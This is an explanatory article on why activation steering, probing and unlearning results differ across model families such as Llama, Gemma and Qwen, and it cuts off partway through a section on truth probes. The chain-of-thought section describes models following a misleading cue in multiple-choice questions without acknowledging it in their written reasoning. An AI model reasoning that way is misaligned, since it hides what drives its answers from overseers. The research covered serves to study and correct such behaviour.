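# Why representation engineering results vary so much between model families

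## What is representation engineering, and how do model families differ?

Representation engineering is a set of techniques for reading or changing a language model's behaviour through its internal activations, the numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step pipeline in which a researcher identifies how the model represents a concept, such as honesty, and then manipulates that representation to control the model's behaviour. A method that works on one family of models often fails to generalize to another, where it may have a weaker effect, need different settings or do nothing. It is often unclear whether the difference comes from the models or from how researchers measured them.

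Zou and colleagues proposed the name "representation engineering" in 2023 for methods that start from patterns across many neurons. The Center for AI Safety's *Representation Engineering* calls this a "top-down" approach, in contrast to work that traces connections from node to node. The practice is slightly older. Earlier that year, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) described steering a model with the difference between its activations on two opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate.

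### Inside a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention sub-layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which processes each position separately. Neither replaces the vector; both add to it. In a lightly simplified version of the notation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer ℓ computes

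h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Below, "activation" means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Its norm, written ‖h‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

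### Steering, probing and unlearning

To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream while the model is running. The usual recipe for the vector is a difference of means: the mean activation on examples with some property, minus the mean activation on examples without it. If v is that vector and α a number that sets the strength, steering replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv.

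Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vectors from multiple-choice questions. They ran each question twice, once with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer, and recorded the activations at the answer letter. One vector captured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They told Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, that people should eat only dessert at every meal. When they added the vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, the model replied that this was a great idea, and with a multiplier of −2 it declined to recommend the diet. Larger multipliers made the text worse.

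The same steering coefficient α can make a large change in one model and a small change in another, as a toy example with two numbers per activation shows. Suppose two flattering answers produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and two frank answers produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (3, 4), which has length 5. If a new activation is h = (−6, 8), which has length 10, steering with α = 1 changes it to (−3, 12). The added vector is half as long as the activation, so its relative strength is 0.5. If a second model has the activation (−60, 80) at the same point, the same v and α give (−57, 84), and the relative strength is only 0.05. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) avoids this mismatch by fixing the relative strength c instead of α. It scales v to length 1, multiplies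 it by c‖h‖, and adds the result to h.

The layer and strength together make up the operating point. Studies also take activations from different token positions. Panickssery and colleagues use the answer letter, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the position just before the answer, and Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, uses the last token of the prompt. The difference-of-means vectors that two papers report for the same model can therefore differ.

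Adding any large enough vector will disturb a model, so careful researchers also test control directions, which are random or unrelated vectors of the same length. Xu steered Gemma 2 9B, a Google DeepMind model, towards explaining things by analogy. The steering vector raised a combined score for analogy, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 on a five-point scale, while random vectors left it at about 3.22.

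A linear probe uses the same geometry to read activations without changing them. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of h and classifies the activation by comparing that sum with a threshold. In the toy model, the weights (3, 4) and the threshold 26.5 separate the flattering answers, which score 32 and 46, from the frank ones, which score 15 and 13. The new activation (−6, 8) scores 14, so the probe classifies it as frank. After steering with α = 1, it scores 39, so the probe classifies it as flattering. This change in score does not show whether the model's reply changes too. Wu and colleagues stress that a model does not necessarily use a variable that can be decoded from its activations.

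Probes and steering vectors rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) finds much stronger support for this being true of some concepts than of all. One model family could also encode a given concept as a direction while another does not.

Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering to include changes to a model's weights. Their definition therefore covers one type of unlearning, which retrains the model until text about an unwanted subject no longer produces the activations it used to, while activations on other text stay roughly the same. Unlike a steering vector, which a user can switch off, this change is permanent.

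### What separates one family from another

A model family is a group of models from one developer and one generation that largely share a design, a tokenizer and a training recipe, such as Llama 3.1 from Meta, Gemma 2 from Google DeepMind or Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba. A developer's training data can change between generations. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes collecting twice as many pretraining tokens for Qwen 3 as for Qwen 2.5 and going from 29 languages to 119. Comparisons across families use models whose weights anyone can download, because the methods need access to a model's internals.

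Tokenizers differ considerably between model families. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports that the same 1,997 Korean sentences average 98.2 tokens in LLaMA 7B, 73.7 in Mistral 7B and 45.7 in Qwen 2.5 7B. LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B both have vocabularies of 32,000 entries, so vocabulary size alone does not determine how a tokenizer splits text. Chat models also add a template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. These tokens vary between families, so the "last token of the prompt" may be a different symbol in each.

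Normalization layers rescale activations to keep training stable. They can come before a sub-layer, after it, or both, and their placement may affect how much an added vector changes later computation. Training has two broad phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, and post-training turns the base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, preference training and safety tuning. Developers choose different data and methods for both phases. Models also differ in size, which includes the number of layers, the width of the residual stream and the parameter count.

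Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 differ on all of these points. Most of the entries below come from the developers' reports, *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | about 256,000 tokens | 151,643 regular tokens |
| Normalization | input and output of each sub-layer | input only |
| Pretraining data | 2, 8 or 13 trillion tokens, depending on size; mainly English | 18 trillion tokens |
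| Instruction data in pretraining | none, according to Xu | present, according to Xu |
| Post-training | supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, averaging of several models | supervised fine-tuning, then offline and online reinforcement learning |
| Open sizes (parameters) | 2, 9 and 27 billion | seven, from 0.5 to 72 billion |

The evidence for the row on instruction data is uneven. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states that pretraining for the previous Qwen generation included multi-task instruction data, as in earlier Qwen models. Gemma 2's developers list web documents, code and science articles among their sources, but the stronger claim that pretraining contained no instruction data comes from Xu.

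### Why comparing two families cannot isolate a cause

Suppose a steering recipe works better on Qwen 2.5 than on Gemma 2. Every row of the table could help explain the gap. Because the gap is a single number, it would look the same whether it came from Gemma 2's extra normalization, Qwen 2.5's instruction data, or both. The base models of the two families respond differently to steering, which Xu attributes to instruction data. That may well be right, but comparing the families cannot rule out normalization.

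Testing more model families does not necessarily show why results differ. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. They looked for a link between steering failures and the number of layers, the number of attention heads, vocabulary size, width, activation function and several other design features. They found no pattern, except that Gemma 2 9B's internal dynamics looked unlike those of the other models. They acknowledge that the models all had different training data and optimization pipelines, which could have hidden an effect of design.

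Comparing different sizes within a family doesn't isolate the effect of size on steering either, because developers sometimes train the sizes differently. Google DeepMind trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to match the predictions of a larger model (distillation), but trained the 27B version from scratch. Alibaba trained the smallest Qwen 2 model on 12 trillion tokens and the larger dense ones on 7 trillion.

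The choice of checkpoints can also confound model family with other traits. Wu and colleagues audited 17 models from five developers, using base models for Qwen and instruction-tuned models for Llama. They mixed the two types deliberately, to test whether their findings depended on the stage of training, but any gap between Qwen and Llama in their sample is also a gap between base and instruction-tuned models.

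Comparisons that hold most traits fixed are more informative. A base model and its instruction-tuned version share their architecture and pretraining, so a difference between them points to post-training. Researchers can similarly compare stages of pretraining by using checkpoints saved during a single training run. Da Silva and colleagues used the public checkpoints of OLMo, a fully open model, to test whether a second stage of pretraining had caused one of the patterns they saw. They found no significant difference between the ends of the first and second stages, though they add that testing one model is not enough to settle the question. The cleanest design would be to train two models that differ in only one trait. Developers sometimes do this. The Gemma team compared two versions of its 9B model that differed in the type of attention, but it scored them on ordinary benchmarks, and outside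 researchers can rarely afford to run such experiments at that scale.

### Three meanings of failure

When researchers report that a method "fails on another model", they may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different explanation.

If someone applies the layer and strength from a study of Llama 2 to a Qwen model and sees no effect, that is weak evidence about the Qwen model, partly because the same layer number can fall at a different relative depth in each model. Layer 13 is near the middle of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, but in the first fifth of the 72B version, which has 80.

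A more serious failure is one that persists after retuning, when the researcher derives a new vector on the new model, searches over layers and strengths, and still finds no setting that works. Da Silva and colleagues measured failure before and after retuning with function vectors, a method that sums the average outputs of selected attention heads and adds the sum to the residual stream. The vector should make the model perform a task, such as giving the antonym of a word, without worked examples in the prompt. They counted how often it recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples would give. It did so in 20% of the combinations of model and task with the original number of heads and strength, and in 52% after a search over both. Changing the settings therefore fixed the failure in about a third of the combinations, while no setting they tried was good enough in just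 under half. Da Silva and colleagues say their search was not exhaustive, so other settings might have worked in some of those.

Failure to transfer is a separate problem, in which a vector computed in one model has no useful effect when added to another. We should expect this by default. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Imagine a copy of the toy model above with its axes turned by 90 degrees. It gives the same answers to every prompt, but its flattery vector is (−4, 3), at a right angle to the original (3, 4), so adding the original vector would not move it towards flattery. Both models are equally steerable, each with its own vector. Real families can also differ in width, which makes the addition impossible. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B have the same width,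 3,584 numbers, so a vector from one can be added to the other, but there is no reason to expect the result to be meaningful. Transfer is more likely to work between a base model and the chat model trained from it, which Panickssery and colleagues tested with Llama 2 7B.

The effect of steering also varies within a single model. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, a vector that works on average can do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others, and steering does not work at all for some behaviours. When two studies steer different behaviours in different families, it is easy to mistake this variation for a difference between the families.

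## How much does steering vary from one model family to another?

The most direct way to measure variation between families is to run the same method on the same tasks in many models. Da Silva and colleagues did this for three steering methods that earlier researchers had tested on only a few models each. The methods helped some models a great deal, did nothing for many others and made a few worse. None of the three uses an ordinary difference-of-means vector, so the results may not carry over to steering with one.

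### DoLa

DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") is meant to make a model's answers more factual without adding a vector. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to show which token the model would predict at that depth. Chuang and colleagues, who proposed DoLa in 2024, assumed that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers. If so, a token whose probability rises steeply between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be correct than a token whose probability was already high in the early layer.

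For each new token, DoLa computes logit-lens probabilities at a set of candidate layers and picks the layer that differs most from the final one. It discards tokens with a very low final probability and scores every remaining token x by

score(x) = log(final probability of x / early probability of x).

A softmax then turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is". At the early layer, Sydney has a probability of 0.4 and Canberra 0.1. At the final layer, Sydney has 0.5 and Canberra 0.4. Sydney's probability grows by a factor of 1.25 and Canberra's by a factor of 4, so DoLa picks Canberra.

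Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using the benchmarks TruthfulQA and FACTOR. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the one correct option first, and its MC2 score is the share of probability that falls on correct options. FACTOR tests whether the model ranks the true continuation of a news text above false ones. The table gives each score without and with DoLa, at the best settings found for each model. The "original scoring" column gives DoLa's MC2 score under the method Chuang and colleagues used, which contained an error.

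| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC2 with DoLa, original scoring | FACTOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 0.62 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 0.60 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 0.62 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.63 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.63 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.61 | 67 → 67 |
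| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.65 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.47 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.65 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 0.57 | 82 → 82 |

Llama 7B is the only model with a clear gain on every measure, and Llama is the only family that Chuang and colleagues had tested. Pythia 6.9B gained on TruthfulQA but lost three points on FACTOR. Qwen 2 72B got worse on TruthfulQA even at its best settings. The result for Qwen 2 7B is uncertain. The paper's main results show a loss, but its appendix lists a lower baseline, and against that baseline the model gained slightly.

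The scoring error arose because Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax. An answer's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are negative, so each extra token lowers the total. The raw DoLa scores were positive, so each extra token raised it. A six-token answer scoring 2 per token would beat a three-token answer scoring 3 per token, by 12 to 9. In many TruthfulQA questions the longest option is also the correct one, so this bias toward longer answers looked like truthfulness.

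To test how much the bias could do alone, Da Silva and colleagues left out DoLa and added a positive constant to all of the model's final-layer scores. In Llama 7B this raised MC1 from 0.26 to 0.32 and MC2 from 0.41 to 0.62, almost exactly what DoLa had achieved with the original scoring. DoLa still helped Llama 7B after the error was corrected. Its MC1 stayed at 0.32, and its MC2 fell to 0.52 but remained well above the baseline.

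The correction matters more for the comparison between families. DoLa raises MC2 in eight of the ten models with the original scoring, but only Llama 7B and Pythia gain more than 0.02 with the corrected scoring. The scoring error made the method appear to generalize, so it hid a difference between models rather than creating a false one.

### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to replace worked examples in a prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", most models answer "small". These methods store the effect of the examples in an activation, so that the model can give the same answer to "big →" alone.

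To build a function vector, a researcher runs many prompts, each with ten worked examples, and records the mean output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention sub-layer. The researcher then runs prompts with scrambled examples, inserts the mean output of one head at a time, and measures how much this restores the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of the n heads that help most. The researcher multiplies this vector by a strength λ and adds it to the residual stream at one layer.

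A task vector is simpler because the only setting to choose is the layer. The researcher copies the whole activation at that layer from a prompt with five worked examples and pastes it over the activation at the same layer in a prompt with no examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tested both on word-pair tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation between English and four other languages. They divided each model's accuracy with steering by its accuracy with five worked examples (five-shot accuracy), so that a model would not look hard to steer because it was bad at the task. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations that reached each fraction of five-shot accuracy.

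| | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, after search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The rise from 20% to 52% suggests that many apparent differences between families are differences in which settings suit them, such as the number of heads used to build the vector. When the task is to name capital cities, GPT-J 6B, an older model that featured heavily in the original work on function vectors, nearly reaches its best score with 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B v0.3 barely responds until the vector includes 128 of its 1,024 heads, and it keeps improving up to 512. The default for models of this size was 2 or 16 heads, which would make Mistral look impossible to steer on this task.

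The 52% figure could be somewhat too high. The search tried up to 64 combinations of head count and strength at every layer and kept the best score on 50 word pairs. With so many attempts, some settings will score well by luck. The search also left out many possible settings, which biases the figure downward. Even the 20% figure includes a search over layers, so a researcher who also copied the layer from another model would probably see a lower success rate.

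Even with retuning, function vectors never reached half of five-shot accuracy in 24% of the combinations. These failures were not clearly tied to model family. Translation from English into another language was difficult for many models, but otherwise there was almost no pattern in where function vectors succeeded or failed. Gemma 2 gave mixed results, with the 27B model doing especially badly, while OLMo 2 did fairly well.

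Which models are easy to steer also depends on the method. On average, function vectors worked better in post-trained models than in their base versions, while task vectors worked worse. Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and all seven responded reasonably well, but software changes prevented them from running the method on Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. Neither set of results is a general ranking of how steerable the models are.

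### The search for a cause

Da Silva and colleagues found only one oddity when they compared architectures, which was Gemma 2 9B. In its early layers, the logit lens already gives a single token a probability of nearly 1. They note that Google DeepMind trained the model by distillation, but they did not test whether distillation causes the effect, and Gemma 2 has other unusual features that might explain it, including its extra normalization.

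They had more evidence about why DoLa failed. When they used the logit lens to track the right and wrong answers across layers, both answers' probabilities started low and then rose at the same layer. An early layer therefore contains little information about which answer is true, so contrasting it with the last layer should not help. This is a plausible reason for DoLa to fail, but it does not explain why DoLa raised TruthfulQA scores in Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B and not in the others, since they describe the same pattern in those two models.

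This late rise already appeared in the OLMo checkpoints after 100 billion tokens, early in a first pretraining stage of about 2.7 trillion tokens. That is evidence against the second stage being its cause.

They also speculate that the amount of training data plays a role. The DoLa results partly fit this. Pythia 6.9B was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 7B on 1 trillion, the two lowest totals among the nine models for which Da Silva and colleagues list a figure. But these are also two of the oldest models in the group, and newer models differ in much more than the amount of data. OLMo's early checkpoints also make the idea less convincing, because they show the late rise with less training than Pythia had. Running DoLa on those checkpoints would be a better test, because it would show whether an effect is there at first and then fades.

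### Same size, same tasks, different families

A newer comparison removes size as an explanation by using models of similar size. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. It mainly studies cases where steering works even though the logit lens does not reveal the answer, but it also reports steering accuracy on twelve tasks for all six models. Each function vector is the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without them. Nadaf searched over layers and steering strengths for every model and kept the best result.

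Some tasks worked in every model. Steering produced the past tense with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.98 and plurals with 0.85 to 1.00. On other tasks the families were far apart:

| Task | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word | Mistral models: 0.03 to 0.09 | Llama and Gemma models: 0.41 to 0.87 |
| Name the category a word belongs to | Llama base: 0.09 | Gemma base: 0.90 |

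Function vectors generalize well across model families for past tenses and plurals, but they fail on Mistral for capitalization. Conclusions about how well they generalize therefore depend on which tasks a study includes.

Prompt wording is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each task and tested vectors from one template on prompts from another. In Llama's base model, among the tasks where steering worked at all, the largest average loss from changing the template was 0.18, compared with a difference of 0.82 between Llama and Gemma on word categories.

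A more likely explanation is that the models are not equally good at the tasks to begin with. Accuracy without steering or examples correlated with steering accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect abilities a model already has. These scores are raw accuracies, whereas Da Silva and colleagues divided theirs by five-shot accuracy, so a near-zero score for Mistral on capitalization could mean that the vector fails to trigger an ability Mistral has, or that Mistral has little ability to capitalize with these prompts. Scoring may also contribute, because an answer counts only if it contains the expected word. A model that answers "animal" where the list has "mammal" could score badly without being harder to steer.

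### Does the direction matter?

Two models can both respond to a steering vector but differ in how much the vector's direction matters. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found this by comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model. They gave each model prompts whose worked examples had shuffled answers, then added a function vector to restore the correct behaviour.

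The experiment measured success by the margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative. An effect of 1 means steering improved the margin as much as replacing the final token's activations, at the chosen layer and every later one, with those from a prompt containing correct examples. Repeat tests used other vectors of the same length.

| Added vector | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
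| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Three other meaningful directions | 0.61 to 0.67 | at most 0.09 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | at most 0.09 |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked, but in Qwen, all three of the other meaningful directions did at least as well. Two of these were differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so it is not very surprising that they helped. The third was the function vector for a different task, and its success is harder to reconcile with the idea that the intended vector carries task-specific instructions. Without these comparisons, the intended vector would have seemed to work in Qwen as expected.

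These results don't yet show a difference between Qwen and Llama as families, because Shih and colleagues tested only one model of each, on different tasks. Qwen turned verbs into the past tense, and Llama translated from English to Spanish. They chose each pairing because steering worked well there. The steering was also stronger in Qwen, where the vector was 77 times as long as the typical change that correct examples cause at that layer, compared with 26 times in Llama. A very large vector may make the exact direction matter less, although the weak effect of the random vector in Qwen shows that size alone is not enough. Running both tasks on both models at matched strengths would help separate the effects of model, task and strength.

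### Steering towards faithful reasoning

The experiments so far involve answers of a word or two. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. They added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion in favour of a wrong option. Models often follow such a cue without mentioning it, so the researchers tried to steer them to acknowledge it in their reasoning.

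With the professor cue, steering raised Gemma 3 12B's acknowledgment rate by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The gain was 10 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the effect was close to zero on MMLU and BBH and slightly positive on GPQA, where it depended heavily on the type of cue. In Gemma 3 4B, the effect was close to zero on all three.

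Gemma 3 12B differs from Gemma 3 4B about as much as it differs from Qwen 3.5 9B, so it is doubtful that model family explains the gap between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen. Size is a possible explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

How Nguyen and colleagues built the vector made little difference. They compared four methods, including one that needs no output from the model and one that never refers to a specific cue. On MMLU, all four raised acknowledgment in Gemma 3 12B by 24 to 28 points. Vectors also transferred well between datasets. In Qwen, vectors from MMLU and BBH did not increase acknowledgment on the datasets they came from but did increase it on GPQA. Whether a vector appears to work can therefore depend on the test questions.

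The null results are weaker evidence than they seem because Nguyen and colleagues tested few combinations of layer and strength. They scaled every vector to length 1 and tried the same three strengths, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, in all three models. If the models' activations differ in length, the same strength is a larger relative change in some models than in others. They steered at the layer where a probe best predicted acknowledgment, but they note that this is a weak criterion because probe accuracy had no relationship with the effect of steering across the GPQA cues. A wider search might find settings that work in Gemma 3 4B.

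Steering can also change many answers even when its average effect is near zero. The main measure is the share of answers that started acknowledging the cue minus the share that stopped. In several cases both shares were large and nearly equal, so steering did change the model's reasoning, but not in a consistent direction.

### Can models detect a steering vector?

Researchers also use steering to test introspection. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced one such test, concept injection, in late 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it. A researcher adds the vector for a concept to a model's activations, then asks whether the model can detect an injected thought and name it. Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models, and other researchers have since tried the test on models with public weights.

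Studies of whether models can detect injected thoughts have conflicting results. The post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success by Lindsey's definition, even after a search over layers and strengths. *Mechanisms of introspective awareness* reports that Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts, and does so better than other open models of similar size. That paper counts a model as successful only if it reports an injected thought more often when there is one than when there is none. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall picture "fairly messy".

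Some of the disagreement may come from the test. *Introspection or entropy* found that injections also make open models more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. A model with a stronger bias towards "yes" would then appear more introspective. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models cannot reliably tell an injection from a manipulation of the input text, so their success at detecting injections may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Shiller argues that such factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, but adds that outsiders cannot directly test the most promising models, which belong to the leading companies.

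The prompt can also strongly affect whether a model reports an injection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anything had been injected, although its internal activations showed signs of detection. The detection rate rose sharply when the prompt included information about how introspection could work in such a model. A model can therefore seem unable to detect injections under one prompt but not another, so comparisons between families should use several prompts.

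## Do probes vary as much as steering does?

Probes usually give more consistent results than steering across model families on the kind of data they were trained on, but much less so on new kinds of data. Unlike a steering vector, a probe has no strength to tune and cannot garble the model's text, which may explain why its results vary less.

### How researchers train and test probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through a model, records the activation at a chosen layer and token position, and fits the weights that best separate the two classes. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out examples, because activations have so many entries that a linear probe can usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly even if the labels are random.

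Most of the studies below report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes but gives the negative examples the higher scores. In the toy model from the first section, both flattering answers score higher than both frank ones, so the AUROC is 1.

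Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the score. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this by randomly swapping the labels within 45 pairs of true and false sentences and repeating the search over layers. The best layer had an average AUROC of 0.588, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance.

Even a valid high probe score does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose one entry of the activation records whether the prompt is in capital letters, and no later layer uses that entry. A probe will detect capital letters perfectly, but changing the entry will not affect the model's answer.

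Some common controls do not show whether a model relies on the information a probe detects. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B and on a copy with random weights. The AUROC was 1.0 for the real model and 0.50 to 0.58 for the copy, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that removing a single direction from the activations of three models of about 7 billion parameters reduced hallucination detection to chance, which locates the information the probes rely on. To test whether the model also relies on it, a researcher has to change the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

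### City maps, number neurons and language neurons

Linear probes could predict the locations of cities in all 17 models that Wu and colleagues audited. They gave each model the words "The city of" followed by the name of one of 45 cities, and trained the probes to predict the city's latitude and longitude. On held-out cities, the probes explained between 43% and 68% of the variation in each coordinate. With shuffled labels, they explained almost none. The differences between models do not follow family lines. For longitude, the probes explained 67% of the variation in Qwen3 0.6B but only 43% in Qwen3 32B, a gap nearly as wide as the full range. Some of this difference is probably noise, because there were so few cities. The experiment does not test whether the models use this location information to answer questions.

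The audit's results for individual neurons depend much more on the method. Wu and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 40 to look for neurons in the feed-forward sub-layers that respond to a number's size. Some of these neurons are monotonic, meaning their activation keeps rising or keeps falling as the number grows. Others have a bell-shaped response that peaks at a particular number, such as 17, and falls off on either side.

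Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number turned up only monotonic ones. This was a result of the ranking, because a curve that rises and then falls has little linear correlation with anything that only rises. When Wu and colleagues fitted curves that could bend, they found bell-shaped neurons in every model, but not in equal numbers:

| Family | Bell-shaped share of the 30 best-tuned neurons |
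|---|---|
| Llama (4 models) | 17% to 43% |
| Mistral (2 models) | 17% and 40% |
| Phi (2 models) | 13% and 27% |
| Gemma 2 (2 models) | 23% in the 9B model, 0% in the 27B model |
| Qwen (7 models) | 0% to 10% |

The exact share of bell-shaped neurons depends on the threshold used to classify them, but the low share in Qwen looks like a real family difference. Using only base models for Qwen doesn't seem to explain it, because Phi-4 was also a base model and had a share of 27%.

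Wu and colleagues also switched off the neurons most closely tied to Chinese or to English and measured how much worse each model became at predicting text in each language. They first ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each one affects the model's predictions. With this ranking, switching off Chinese neurons hurt prediction of Chinese text more than English in all 17 models, but switching off English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

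Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons by how strongly they respond to each language and tested nine models. With this ranking, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven models. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, although the counts are tied. A claim that models keep Chinese more separate than English would therefore depend on how the neurons are ranked. The two models without a significant Chinese effect were both Qwen models, so the choice of ranking also affects which families seem to differ.

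### Sentiment and truth

A wide range in probe accuracy can come from one or two weak models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built the same sentiment probe for 11 models, and its accuracy ranged from 67% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 96% on Gemma 2 27B. Nine of the models reached at least 90%, including Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, so the 1.5B model's low score is not typical of Qwen 2.5.

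Vicidomini tested two kinds of truth probe on 14 small models, using the same protocol for all of them. The data were 250 pairs of factual sentences, one true and one false, that differ only in their last word. One was a full linear probe, and the other used only the main direction of the differences between true and false sentences. The table gives the AUROC of both probes, along with the share of facts that the models could complete correctly themselves.

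| Models | Facts recalled | Full probe | Single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B (5 models) | 28–40% | 0.76–0.88 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 36–42% | 0.83–0.90 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruction-tuned | 34–36% | 0.88 | 0.78–0.88 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 31% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Granite, 1B and 3B | 26–34% | 0.81–0.83 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Phi-2 | 38% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
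| OLMo 2 1B | 33% | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Probes detect truth much better in some of these models than in others. Knowledge of the facts does not explain this well, since Phi-2 recalled more facts than either Granite model but scored lower with the full probe.

Some of the differences depend on how the researcher reads the activations. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 0.79 and Llama 3.2 1B scores 0.69 with a single direction, but they score 0.85 and 0.83 with the full probe. Both models contain similar amounts of information about truth, but more of it lies along one direction in Qwen. This could matter for steering, which usually adds a single direction.

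Punctuation also affects probe results. Vicidomini ended each sentence with a full stop and took the activation there. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, and a probe can use the identity of that word. Removing the full stop reduced the average gap between the full probe and the single direction from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models. A researcher who left it out could conclude that truth lies along one direction in every family.

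### Truth probes and the word "not"

A probe that recognizes true statements should also work on statements that contain "not". Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, which only requires the probe to do better than chance.

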